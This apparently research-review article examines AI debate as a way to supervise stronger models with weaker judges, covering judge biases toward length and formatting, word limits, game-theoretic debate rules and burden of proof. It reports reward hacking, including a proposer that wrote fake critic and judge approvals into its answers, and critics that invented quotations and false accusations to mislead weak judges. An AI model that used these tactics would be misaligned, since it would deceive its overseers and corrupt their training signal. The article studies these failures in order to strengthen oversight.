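The wordier version, which also added a supporting reason, raised support for its side by 11.1 percentage points, but that estimate is uncertain (95% interval from slightly below zero to 22.3). Pooling it with three other manipulations, including jargon and logical fallacies, gave a clearer shift of 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so these figures describe tactics chosen because they showed promise, much as a trained debater would choose them.

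So an opponent's rebuttal did not cancel the advantage. Noticing the tactic may have helped. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Those people may have been more careful readers, so the result doesn't show that telling judges to look for evidence would make them more accurate.

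### Padding and model judges

Researchers can test a model judge on answers that differ in length but not in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each original and its expansion a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the judge always picks the longer answer.

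A different method is to take ordinary pairs of answers and check whether the longer one tends to win. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 in every case. They concluded that verbosity bias had become small. Five judges appear in both studies:

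| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs | Correlation on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Llama 3.3 shows almost no bias on ordinary answers but a large one on padded pairs. Ordinary answers also differ in accuracy, relevance and much else, which can hide a preference for padding. The padded pairs are the better guide for debate training, because a debater can add filler whenever judges reward it. Soumik also tested whether the judges recognised useful length. Given a full answer and the same answer cut to 40% of its length, all five chose the full one at least 88% of the time, so they could tell when extra text mattered. Three of them also favoured longer answers when the extra text added nothing.

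The models in this table date from 2024 and 2025, and there are no padded-pair scores for the strongest judges of late 2026. The direction of the bias differed between companies' models, so a developer can't infer it from a model's general ability.

Length is only one form of flooding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made similar controlled pairs and compared the models' choices with those of human raters. Models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. The researchers also paired answers that make many vague claims with answers that make a few specific ones, which is close to flooding by breadth. On these pairs, the reward models, which score answers during training, disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

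In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models judge 15 appeal cases that had divided real courts, with two opposing advocates in each, and counted the arguments on each side. In eight of 20 judge set-ups, the number of arguments made a statistically significant difference to who won. Five of these favoured the side with more arguments (four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and GPT-5-nano), and three favoured the side with fewer (two versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1). Even the strongest preferences were modest, with one Qwen judge choosing the side with more arguments 59% of the time and one Gemini judge 43%.

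The advocates averaged about four arguments each, which is too few to count as flooding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments, so its other qualities may have affected the result. The arguments were also hard to count. Two research assistants counted them in 50 submissions and agreed on the number for only one.

### Correcting the judge

Developers can retrain a judge on pairs of answers in which the padded one is marked as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length and four other biases. On average, disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the biased answer fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10. Such corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers that stayed correct while their length changed, and found that some state-of-the-art models now penalise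 long answers.

Correcting for length can also push debaters to exploit another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how this happens when a reward model relies on several superficial features at once. A critic that can no longer win by adding words could, for example, add formatting instead. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias score of 0.76 in favour of answers with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose, nearly twice its score for padding.

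Instructions to the judge have had mixed results. None of Soumik's strategies reduced verbosity bias in every judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the correct labels from 74% to 87% on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. A scoring sheet with five criteria, including completeness, lowered Llama 3.3's agreement on the same pairs from 66.5% to 58.5%.

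Scoring sheets can themselves encourage volume. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which criteria about what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the marks. Longer answers met more of those criteria, but were no better at meeting criteria about what an answer should leave out. A debate judge who gives marks for each flaw a critic raises, and deducts none for false accusations, would create the same incentive.

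### Which judges are most exposed?

Flooding is most dangerous when the judge is weak and a single error is fatal. On a policy question, a judge can form an overall impression and discount a list of quibbles. In a proof, one false step ruins the conclusion, so the judge has to take each objection seriously, and each is another chance to be fooled. Human judges are most vulnerable when they know little about the subject or don't read closely. Model judges that favour padding or longer lists are the obvious risks, but finding no such preference on a fixed test gives only limited reassurance. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic's responses grew longer during training, even though no dropped-argument rule encouraged it.

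Removing that rule is still worthwhile, because an unanswered bad objection then succeeds only when the judge makes a mistake. To keep a correct answer's risk of losing to ten independent bad objections at 10%, the judge could accept each one only about 1% of the time, a tenth of the error rate assumed at the start. Soumik's most successful instruction halved one judge's errors.

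## Do limits on length and on the number of arguments work?

A developer who can't make a judge reject 99% of bad objections can instead limit the length or number of objections the critic raises. The most direct evidence that this helps comes from Kenton and colleagues. In their preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every prompt. After they added a limit, debate produced a more accurate model than training against the judge alone.

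### Word limits in debate training

Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the experiment the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

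In the baseline, the judge read only the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the standard debate, the judge also read a critique, and in a longer version the proposer then wrote a rebuttal. The average of the judge's votes set the reward in all three setups. The researchers also trained one model without a judge, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the answer key, to find out how much perfect feedback would help. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

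The word limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the original solution. The prompt stated the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. Debaters could still reason privately at any length, because only their final text reached the judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
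|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a word-limited critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell because the proposer was learning to impress the judge. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. This lasting plateau matters more than two extra percentage points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

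The baseline proposer had in effect learned to flood the judge with long answers. In one late example, it gave a short solution with the wrong answer to a counting problem, then added several paragraphs in which an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge approved of its work. The real judge accepted the answer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as training went on.

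The proposer didn't develop this habit in the debate runs, although its solutions still had no word limit. The critic, which was itself restrained by a word limit, seems to have restrained the proposer. The critic also had to learn alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline.

### How much of this was due to the limit?

The accuracy figures compare debate under a word limit with no debate, not with debate without a limit. The evidence for the limit's effect comes from preliminary runs, for which the researchers published no numbers. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in those runs, which suggests a large effect, but a reader can't tell how large or consistent it was.

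The experiment also gives little guidance on which limit to choose. The 74.7% figure pools four debate runs, one at each of three word limits and one with a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues report that the runs reached similar peaks and varied about as much as three baseline runs with different random seeds. They note that at 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy held steady. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which the critic takes over is unknown.

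They put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%. This figure is too high, as they acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

A separate test suggests that the limit kept the contest stable. In a run with a 100-word limit, the researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Critics improved until about a quarter of the way through the run, and proposers until about 40%. After that, neither side improved consistently, so the critic did not keep finding better ways to fool the judge, at least within the length of the run.

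### What fits into 100 words

A short critique is enough when the solution has one clear error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers. It worked out that their sum had to be at least about 3.62, assumed the sum could equal 3.62, and calculated its answer from that. The critic objected that no three numbers meeting the problem's conditions have that sum, because the equation they would have to solve has only one real solution. The judge checked this and correctly ruled against the proposer.

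In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values that made three expressions a geometric sequence. The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error" but then made three complaints in about 80 words, all of them invalid. It accused the proposer of applying a formula beyond its stated conditions, rejecting a third value inconsistently, and failing to rule out other answers. The judge reached the right verdict, but even with the critic's length limited, one of the judge's evaluations took more than a thousand words to work through the complaints.

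Word limits can also cut useful criticism, so Kenton and colleagues call for ways of balancing the game that leave the critic more room. It is also unclear how well a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can convey this to a judge. In a further experiment, they rewarded critics using the true answers. A critic learned quite well to classify solutions as right or wrong, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade, but leave the cause to later work.

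### When the judge is weaker

Word limits gave less protection when the judge couldn't check the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic, still under a word limit, began making up quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and it often swayed the judge.

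Adding a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level that the normal judge reached with a critique alone. With the weakened judge, debates both with and without a rebuttal beat the baseline. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal. The proposer also used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details.

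Training sometimes succeeded despite bad critiques. In one variation, the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the weakened judge often believed it. The proposer still learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, reaching roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates with that judge. A proposer can apparently learn from a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as correct answers still win more often than wrong ones.

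### Earlier limits and verified quotations

Earlier debate experiments also limited length. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotations that the software had checked against the story. The judge also lost 0.05 points for every extra round, about the same as for assigning the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 83%. With unlimited rounds, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story.

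Judges can end a debate too soon. In a third of the mistakes judges made in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge ended the debate after a single round, or right after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond to the judge's reasoning. The penalty for extra rounds may have contributed to this.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar debates between language models, with at most 150 words per argument and 900 per debate. They set these limits partly because their judge favoured longer arguments. In a tournament between debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, those with higher targets earned better ratings. Some models overshot their targets by up to 70 words, so the researchers asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

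Khan and colleagues also measured how verified quotations affected the judge's accuracy. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read.

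A judge can confirm with almost no effort that a verified quotation is authentic, but the quotation can still mislead by omitting context. The side with the right answer also has to find the best passage. Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those cases the correct debater had used its evidence poorly. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. A limit on evidence makes such mistakes more damaging.

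In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues applied quotation checking to other questions based on an article, but their mathematics and logic questions had no article to quote from. They also found that cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect on accuracy, although the debaters had no training in using the extra turns well.

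In a mathematics debate, software can check quotations against the problem and the proposer's solution. The critic that bluffed the weakened judge invented quotations, and a program could have flagged each one by searching for the exact words. That search would not have caught a critic that quoted a correct line accurately and called it wrong.

### What can a rule limit?

A debater under a limit will try to increase whatever the limit leaves free.

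| The rule limits | The debater can still increase | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | Words per minute | Fast speech |
| Words | Claims per word | Assertions without reasons |
| Number of points | Claims per point | Several objections packed into one |
| Objections to each claim | Number of claims attacked | An objection to every line |

School debaters got around time limits by spreading, or speaking very fast to fit in more arguments. A word limit prevents this. It also suits language models better than a time limit, because a model's speed doesn't determine how much the judge must read.

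Under a word limit, a critic can still flood the judge by making each argument shorter. Suppose one developed objection of 150 words persuades the judge to reject a correct answer 20% of the time. The critic could use the same space for ten objections of 15 words. If the judge's errors are independent, the ten do equally well when each succeeds only 2.2% of the time (1 − 0.978^10 is about 0.20). The judge therefore has to give almost no credit to bare assertions, or the critic will drop its reasons to make room for more claims. A minimum length for each point would help, though a debater could meet it with padding. Khan and colleagues used a similar rule, rejecting arguments under 70 words.

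Limits on the number of points are harder to enforce than limits on length, because people disagree about what counts as one point. Suttle and Lillis's assistants disagreed about this when working with legal arguments. In the geometric-sequence debate, the critic called its three complaints a single error. Numbering the points doesn't solve this, since one numbered item can contain three accusations joined by commas.

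A limit per claim has a different weakness. If a critic may raise one objection to each step, it can raise twenty against a twenty-step solution, and even more if it can choose where one step ends and the next begins.

Combining limits on length and number leaves less room for these tactics. If the critic is allowed three points of 50 words each, it can't write ten objections without visibly breaking the rule, and it has enough words to give a reason for each objection. The judge could consider only the first complaint in each point, so that adding more wastes words. The critic then has to choose the three objections most worth making.

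Limits on the proposer need more care, because the proposer has to show enough work for the judge to follow. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the proposer write in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### Should the critic get only one objection?

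The tightest limit on points would allow the critic only its strongest objection. Whether this improves training depends on how well the critic can pick out a real flaw. In the earlier calculation, the judge recognised 80% of genuine flaws and accepted 10% of false objections. With ten objections, wrong answers lost only 27 percentage points more often than correct ones.

Now suppose the critic raises one objection. When the answer is wrong, the objection identifies a genuine flaw with probability q and is otherwise false. Wrong answers lose with probability 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) and correct answers lose with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.7q. One objection therefore separates wrong answers from correct ones better than ten do if the critic finds the genuine flaw at least 39% of the time.

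Allowing two or three objections may work better when the critic is often unsure. With three objections, the difference is about 0.57 times the chance that at least one identifies a genuine flaw. Suppose the critic's first choice is right 60% of the time. If at least one of its first three choices is right 80% of the time, three objections give a difference of 45 points, compared with 42 for one. If that chance is only 70%, the difference falls to 40 points and one objection is better. Developers could estimate these chances by running critics on solutions with known errors.

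Even if limited to one objection, the critic can draft ten false ones in private and submit the one most likely to fool the judge. If it could predict the judge perfectly, that objection would defeat a correct answer as often as all ten together, which is about 65% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. No critic predicts that well at first, but training against a fixed judge rewards it for improving. The limit does let the judge spend all its effort on one objection.

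Private selection can also help the side that is right. Khan and colleagues had a model choose the most persuasive of several candidate arguments for each debater. This selection made debaters more persuasive, and as it did, arguing for the correct answer became a bigger advantage and judges became more accurate. Those debates had verified quotations and a debater on each side, so the result may not apply to a lone critic whose objection gets no reply.

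Telling a critic to raise only one objection does not ensure that it will. The standard prompt in Kenton and colleagues' experiment told the critic to name the single error that changed the answer, ignore minor issues, and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and a prompt that openly asked it to argue against the solution led to the same behaviour. The critic's reward came from the judge's votes, so it gained nothing by following the other instructions.

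A developer could enforce the rule with a form in which the critic quotes the faulty step, explains the mistake, and gives the final answer that follows from correcting it. Software could check the quotation, and the judge could disregard anything outside the form. Making the critic commit to a different final answer would also make some bluffs harder, because the judge could test that answer. But a critic may see that a step fails without being able to solve the problem, so this requirement would sometimes exclude a valid objection.

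Limiting a critic to one criticism suits tasks in which a single error is enough to reject the work. A literature review may be poor because of a dozen small omissions, none of which would justify rejecting it on its own, and a critic who could raise only one of them could not show that the review is poor.

### A listener who can hear only two facts

A limit also changes what a judge should conclude from the points it hears. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) analysed this in *Debates and Decisions* with a small mathematical model. Five facts matter to a decision, and each supports one of two debaters. The debater supported by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener knows none and has time to hear only two.

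The debaters can show only facts that support their own side, and they can't lie. Each of the five facts can support either side, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible situations. The listener must choose a rule for awarding the win that gives the wrong verdict in as few of these situations as possible.

Suppose only one debater speaks and wins by showing any two facts that support their side. If exactly two of the five facts support the speaker, which happens in 10 situations, the listener wrongly picks the speaker even though the other three facts favour the opponent.

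The listener can do better by dividing the facts into two groups, with 1, 2 and 3 in one and 4 and 5 in the other, and requiring two facts from the same group. A speaker with three or more facts always has two in one group. A speaker with only two facts wins only if both are in the same group (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5). The number of wrong verdicts drops from ten to four, although the listener still hears just two facts. The requirement makes it harder for a speaker with a weak case to pick out whatever supports that case.

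If both debaters speak at once, with one fact each, the best rules give an average of five wrong verdicts. In one of these rules, the facts are arranged in a circle and the second debater wins if the two chosen facts are neighbours. Under this rule, there are ten situations in which neither side can guarantee a win, so both choose unpredictably and each wins half the time.

The best results come from letting one debater show a fact and the other reply. Glazer and Rubinstein give a rule with only three errors:

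| First debater shows | Second debater wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The first debater wrongly wins when it has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4. It wrongly loses when it has only facts 1, 3 and 5, because the opponent can answer each of them. The rule gives the correct verdict in the other 29 situations.

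Suppose the first debater shows fact 1 and the second replies with fact 4. All five facts matter equally, so a listener who counted points would see a tie, but under the rule the first debater wins. The second debater had room to reply with fact 2 and every reason to do so if it supported their side. Since they didn't, the listener can infer that fact 2 also supports the first debater.

Counting the facts on each side does much worse, because if each debater is allowed one fact, the debate would end in a tie in 30 of the 32 situations. A listener who always broke ties in favour of the same debater would be wrong in 15 of those 30.

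| Procedure | Wrong verdicts in 32 situations |
|---|---|
| One fact each, ties always to the same debater | 15 |
| One speaker, any two facts | 10 |
| Both speak at once, best rule | 5 |
| One speaker, two facts from the same group | 4 |
| One speaks and the other replies, best rule | 3 |

People seem to have some intuition about which counterargument best answers an argument. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine an opponent who had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of them chose Manila, although all four cities were equally relevant. A later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, connects such choices to the way people in a debate often mean more than they literally say. For example, someone who answers evidence about Bangkok with evidence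 about Brussels seems to admit that evidence about Manila would not have helped.

The best rule is hard to state without a table. If the listener can refer only to whether a city is in the Far East, the best rule for a fact and a reply makes seven errors. A rule that requires a single speaker to show two cities from the same region still makes only four errors. A language model could follow the table, but real debates seldom consist of a numbered list of five equally important facts.

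### What if debaters can lie?

These results depend on the debaters being able to prove every fact they present. If a single speaker could assert facts without proof, it would claim a winning pair every time and win in all 32 situations, 16 of them wrongly. An objection written in prose is also an assertion without proof, because a critic can call a correct step wrong. Verified quotations and calculations that a program can check come closer to the model's facts, though debaters may still dispute their relevance.

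Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that allows unproven claims and makes no errors. One debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the other wins by proving that one of them is not. A debater with a majority of the facts in its favour can list three truthfully, but a debater without a majority has to include a false claim. The listener never has to check more than one fact. The rule works because the opponent always knows which claim is false and can prove it, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument can't do.

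Requiring related points could still be useful in AI debate. A judge might require the critic to show both that a step is wrong and that correcting it changes the final answer, and give no credit for two unrelated complaints. A critic with only quibbles about notation, even fifteen of them, could not meet this requirement. A critic that had found an arithmetic mistake could usually show both in a few lines, and the judge could check them by redoing the calculation from that step.

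## Who should win when the judge is still unsure?

A critic may show that a step looks doubtful without showing that correcting it would change the answer. If the proposer can't settle the doubt, the judge still doesn't know who is right when the debate ends, so the rules have to specify who wins.

Courts often face this problem, and lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two different duties. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes the burden of production as the duty to support a claim with evidence once the other party questions it. The burden of persuasion determines who has won after the court has examined all the arguments, and the law assigns it at the start of the trial. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats the burden of persuasion as a threshold of confidence. If the plaintiff must make the court more than 50% confident, the defendant wins when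 the evidence is evenly balanced.

In a debate about a proof, a burden of production might require the critic to name a step and say what is wrong with it before the judge considers the objection. A critic who does this can still lose if it also bears the burden of persuasion, which requires it to convince the judge that the step is false. The presumption is the verdict that stands until somebody meets the burden of persuasion. The judge presumes the answer correct if the critic bears that burden, and wrong if the proposer does.

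### Whately's fortress

Debaters took their idea of presumption from Richard Whately, a Church of England clergyman who published *Elements of Rhetoric* in 1828. Whately distinguished presumption from probability. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent only requires the accuser to prove guilt. It doesn't assume that most prisoners are innocent, and it doesn't take this prisoner's innocence for granted, or it would release the prisoner at once.

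Whately compared presumption to a fortress. Troops who could hold it against any attack may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Likewise, a person facing an unsupported accusation should deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If they instead collect evidence of their innocence, they may find only weak evidence and so raise suspicion.

Whately presumed in favor of existing institutions, because change is not good in itself and those who want it should justify it. But debaters can counter one presumption with another. For example, someone who wants to abolish a restriction can reply that every restriction is an evil, so its defenders must show that it is necessary.

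Walker criticises this flexibility in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, arguing that Whately chose presumptions to suit his own religious beliefs. Whately presumed in favour of infant baptism because the practice was old, which left its opponents to disprove it. Church tradition as a source of doctrine was also old, but he put the burden of proof on its defenders. An AI developer who leaves the presumption open encourages debaters to choose whichever one suits their side.

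American policy debate gives the burden of proof to the affirmative team, which proposes a change. If it doesn't establish its case, it loses, even when the negative team's arguments are weak. In *Government’s Defense of the Status Quo*, Rutledge (2000) describes two kinds of presumption that support this rule. Artificial presumption is a convention for breaking ties, like the baseball rule that a tie goes to the runner. Natural presumption favours whatever already exists, since it has at least proved workable and any change carries unknown risks. Both favour the negative in policy debate, where organisers word the topics to require a significant change.

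Rutledge objected when judges brought this habit to parliamentary debate, where many topics don't call for a change. The side presenting the case was losing about 60% of rounds at most major tournaments in one American league. The burden of proof may have contributed, though those teams also had only 15 minutes to prepare.

A new answer to a mathematics question doesn't replace anything that already works, so natural presumption gives the judge no guidance. It is more useful when a model proposes a change to software that people already use.

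Whately also saw that holding the presumption could be a disadvantage. People who have always accepted a belief may never learn the arguments for it. When they first meet objections, they may think they have to answer every one or give it up. He quoted a fellow clergyman's warning that a well-supported truth can still face objections "numerous, plausible, and by no means easy of solution". He also quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (space entirely filled with matter) and objections to a vacuum, though one of them must exist.

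### Both defaults can be flooded

Suppose a judge hears debates about 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Without flooding, the judge believes 70 of the correct answers, rejects 10, and stays unsure about 20. The judge rejects 60 of the wrong answers, believes 10, and stays unsure about 30.

If the proposer must remove all doubt, the critic only has to keep the judge unsure. Suppose the critic raises enough doubts to make the judge unsure about 40 of the 70 correct answers it would otherwise have believed. If the critic must show a definite flaw, the proposer can add steps until the critic is unlikely to find it. A critic with time to check ten randomly chosen steps has a 50% chance of finding a single false step in a 20-step solution, but only a 5% chance in a 200-step one. Suppose the added steps leave the judge unsure about 40 of the 60 wrong answers it would otherwise have recognised.

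| Tactic | When unsure, the judge | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Correct answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flooding | Rejects | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| No flooding | Accepts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Critic multiplies doubts | Rejects | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Critic multiplies doubts | Accepts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Proposer multiplies steps | Rejects | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Proposer multiplies steps | Accepts | 10 | 80 | 10 |

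Each tactic works against one default and gains nothing under the other, so switching defaults only changes which side has a reason to flood. The table also makes accepting when unsure look better than it is, because it is based on the assumption that bad objections create doubt but never convince the judge. A critic that can persuade the judge of a false flaw gains from flooding under either default.

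The legal scholar Richard Gaskins called the burden of proof "a decision rule for drawing inferences from lack of knowledge". According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), he worried that skilled advocates exploit this rule by arguing that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong. Flooding makes that argument easier to make because it helps create the lack of knowledge.

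### Which side could have proved its case?

A judge can sometimes learn from both sides' failure to prove anything. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) analysed an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify the evidence each side submits but not how much each side knows.

If the arbitrator knew that the plaintiff had complete records, it could assume that anything missing was unfavourable. The plaintiff would then do best to disclose everything, which economists call unravelling. But a party who might not have the evidence can stay silent about bad news and appear ignorant. Shin found equilibria in which the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule based on a probability distribution over the possible facts. The distribution reflects how precise each side's information is likely to be, so the rule changes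 with how well informed the parties are.

A simplified example shows why the burden of proof should fall on the better-informed side. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. When it is true, the proposer can prove it 90% of the time. When it is false, the critic can disprove it 50% of the time. Nobody can prove a falsehood. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, neither side proves its case in 10 of the true cases and 50 of the false ones. A claim left unsettled is therefore false five times out of six, and the judge should find against the proposer. That rule produces 10 wrong verdicts in 200, compared with 50 if the critic bore the burden.

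More generally, if *p* is the proposer's chance of proving a true claim and *c* is the critic's chance of disproving a false one, an undecided claim is true with probability (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)).

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used this kind of reasoning to compare a contest between two parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The contest was better even when the arbitrator was as well informed as the parties on average, because assigning the burden of proof well let the arbitrator learn from contests that seemed inconclusive. In the simplified example, the parties discover the truth 90% and 50% of the time. An arbitrator who discovers it 70% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses is wrong in 15% of cases, compared with 5% for the contest. Shin's 1996 working paper traces the advantage to increasing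 returns, meaning that a further improvement in a party's information is worth more when the party already knows more.

In AI debate, both debaters usually know more than the judge, so the burden of proof should depend on which debater can more easily prove their point. A critic that has found a bug in a program can often give an input that makes the program fail, which is a reason to put the burden on the critic. If the claim rests on reasoning that only the proposer has seen, the proposer should bear the burden. When the debaters are copies of one model, the difference depends on whether it is easier to prove the claim or to prove a flaw in it. Developers could estimate how often each kind of proof succeeds from debates about questions with known answers.

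Flooding can change which side should win by default. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely, a correct proposer can prove its answer 50% of the time, and a critic can expose a wrong answer 90% of the time if the solution is short. When neither succeeds, the answer is 83% likely to be correct. If the proposer stretches the solution to 200 steps and the critic's chance falls to 20%, that likelihood drops to 38%. A judge who then rules against the proposer unless it proves its answer removes the benefit of hiding a flaw among many steps, but also puts honest proposers at a disadvantage when their answers need 200 steps.

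Shin's parties, like Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters, can hide evidence but not invent it. AI debaters may also raise false objections, which add to the errors in these examples if the judge believes them.

### What weak judges do by default

Language models bring their own presumptions to a debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how a critic changed the verdicts of judges weaker than the models they supervised. The tasks were competitive programming problems, competition mathematics, and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working alone, Flash could solve only 12.5% of them, while Pro could solve 62.5%.

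The proposer wrote an answer, and the critic chose whether to agree or disagree. Both then gave further speeches before the judge ruled. For comparison, other judges saw only the answer or, in a format called consultancy, the answer and the proposer's defence of it. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
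| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

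Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. One of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, is a weak success because the judge did about as well when it saw only the answer, so the critic mostly undid the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence. In the code and logic experiments, leaving out the speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference.

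The score is macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for relying on its default. Opus 4.6 was right on about 61% of the puzzles, so a judge that approved every answer would be about 61% accurate without checking anything. F1 for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected (recall) with the share of its rejections that were justified (precision). Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for correct answers. A judge that approves everything scores 0.76 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

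A commenter on the post pointed out that macro-F1 can also mislead, because two judges who guess at random get different scores if one says "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect could account for only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also tried Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted (as in the last column of the table of defaults), which is zero for any judge who guesses. The gains were still significant in all five pairings by this measure.

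The judges started with different defaults. Seeing the critic's opening made the Qwen3.5-35B judge 35 percentage points less likely to approve wrong code, while its approval of correct code hardly changed. Opus 4.5, which had been too ready to reject, became 33 points more likely to approve correct answers but also 8.5 points more likely to approve wrong ones. If a developer tells both judges to "accept when unsure", they may therefore behave quite differently.

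### The threshold for useful judging

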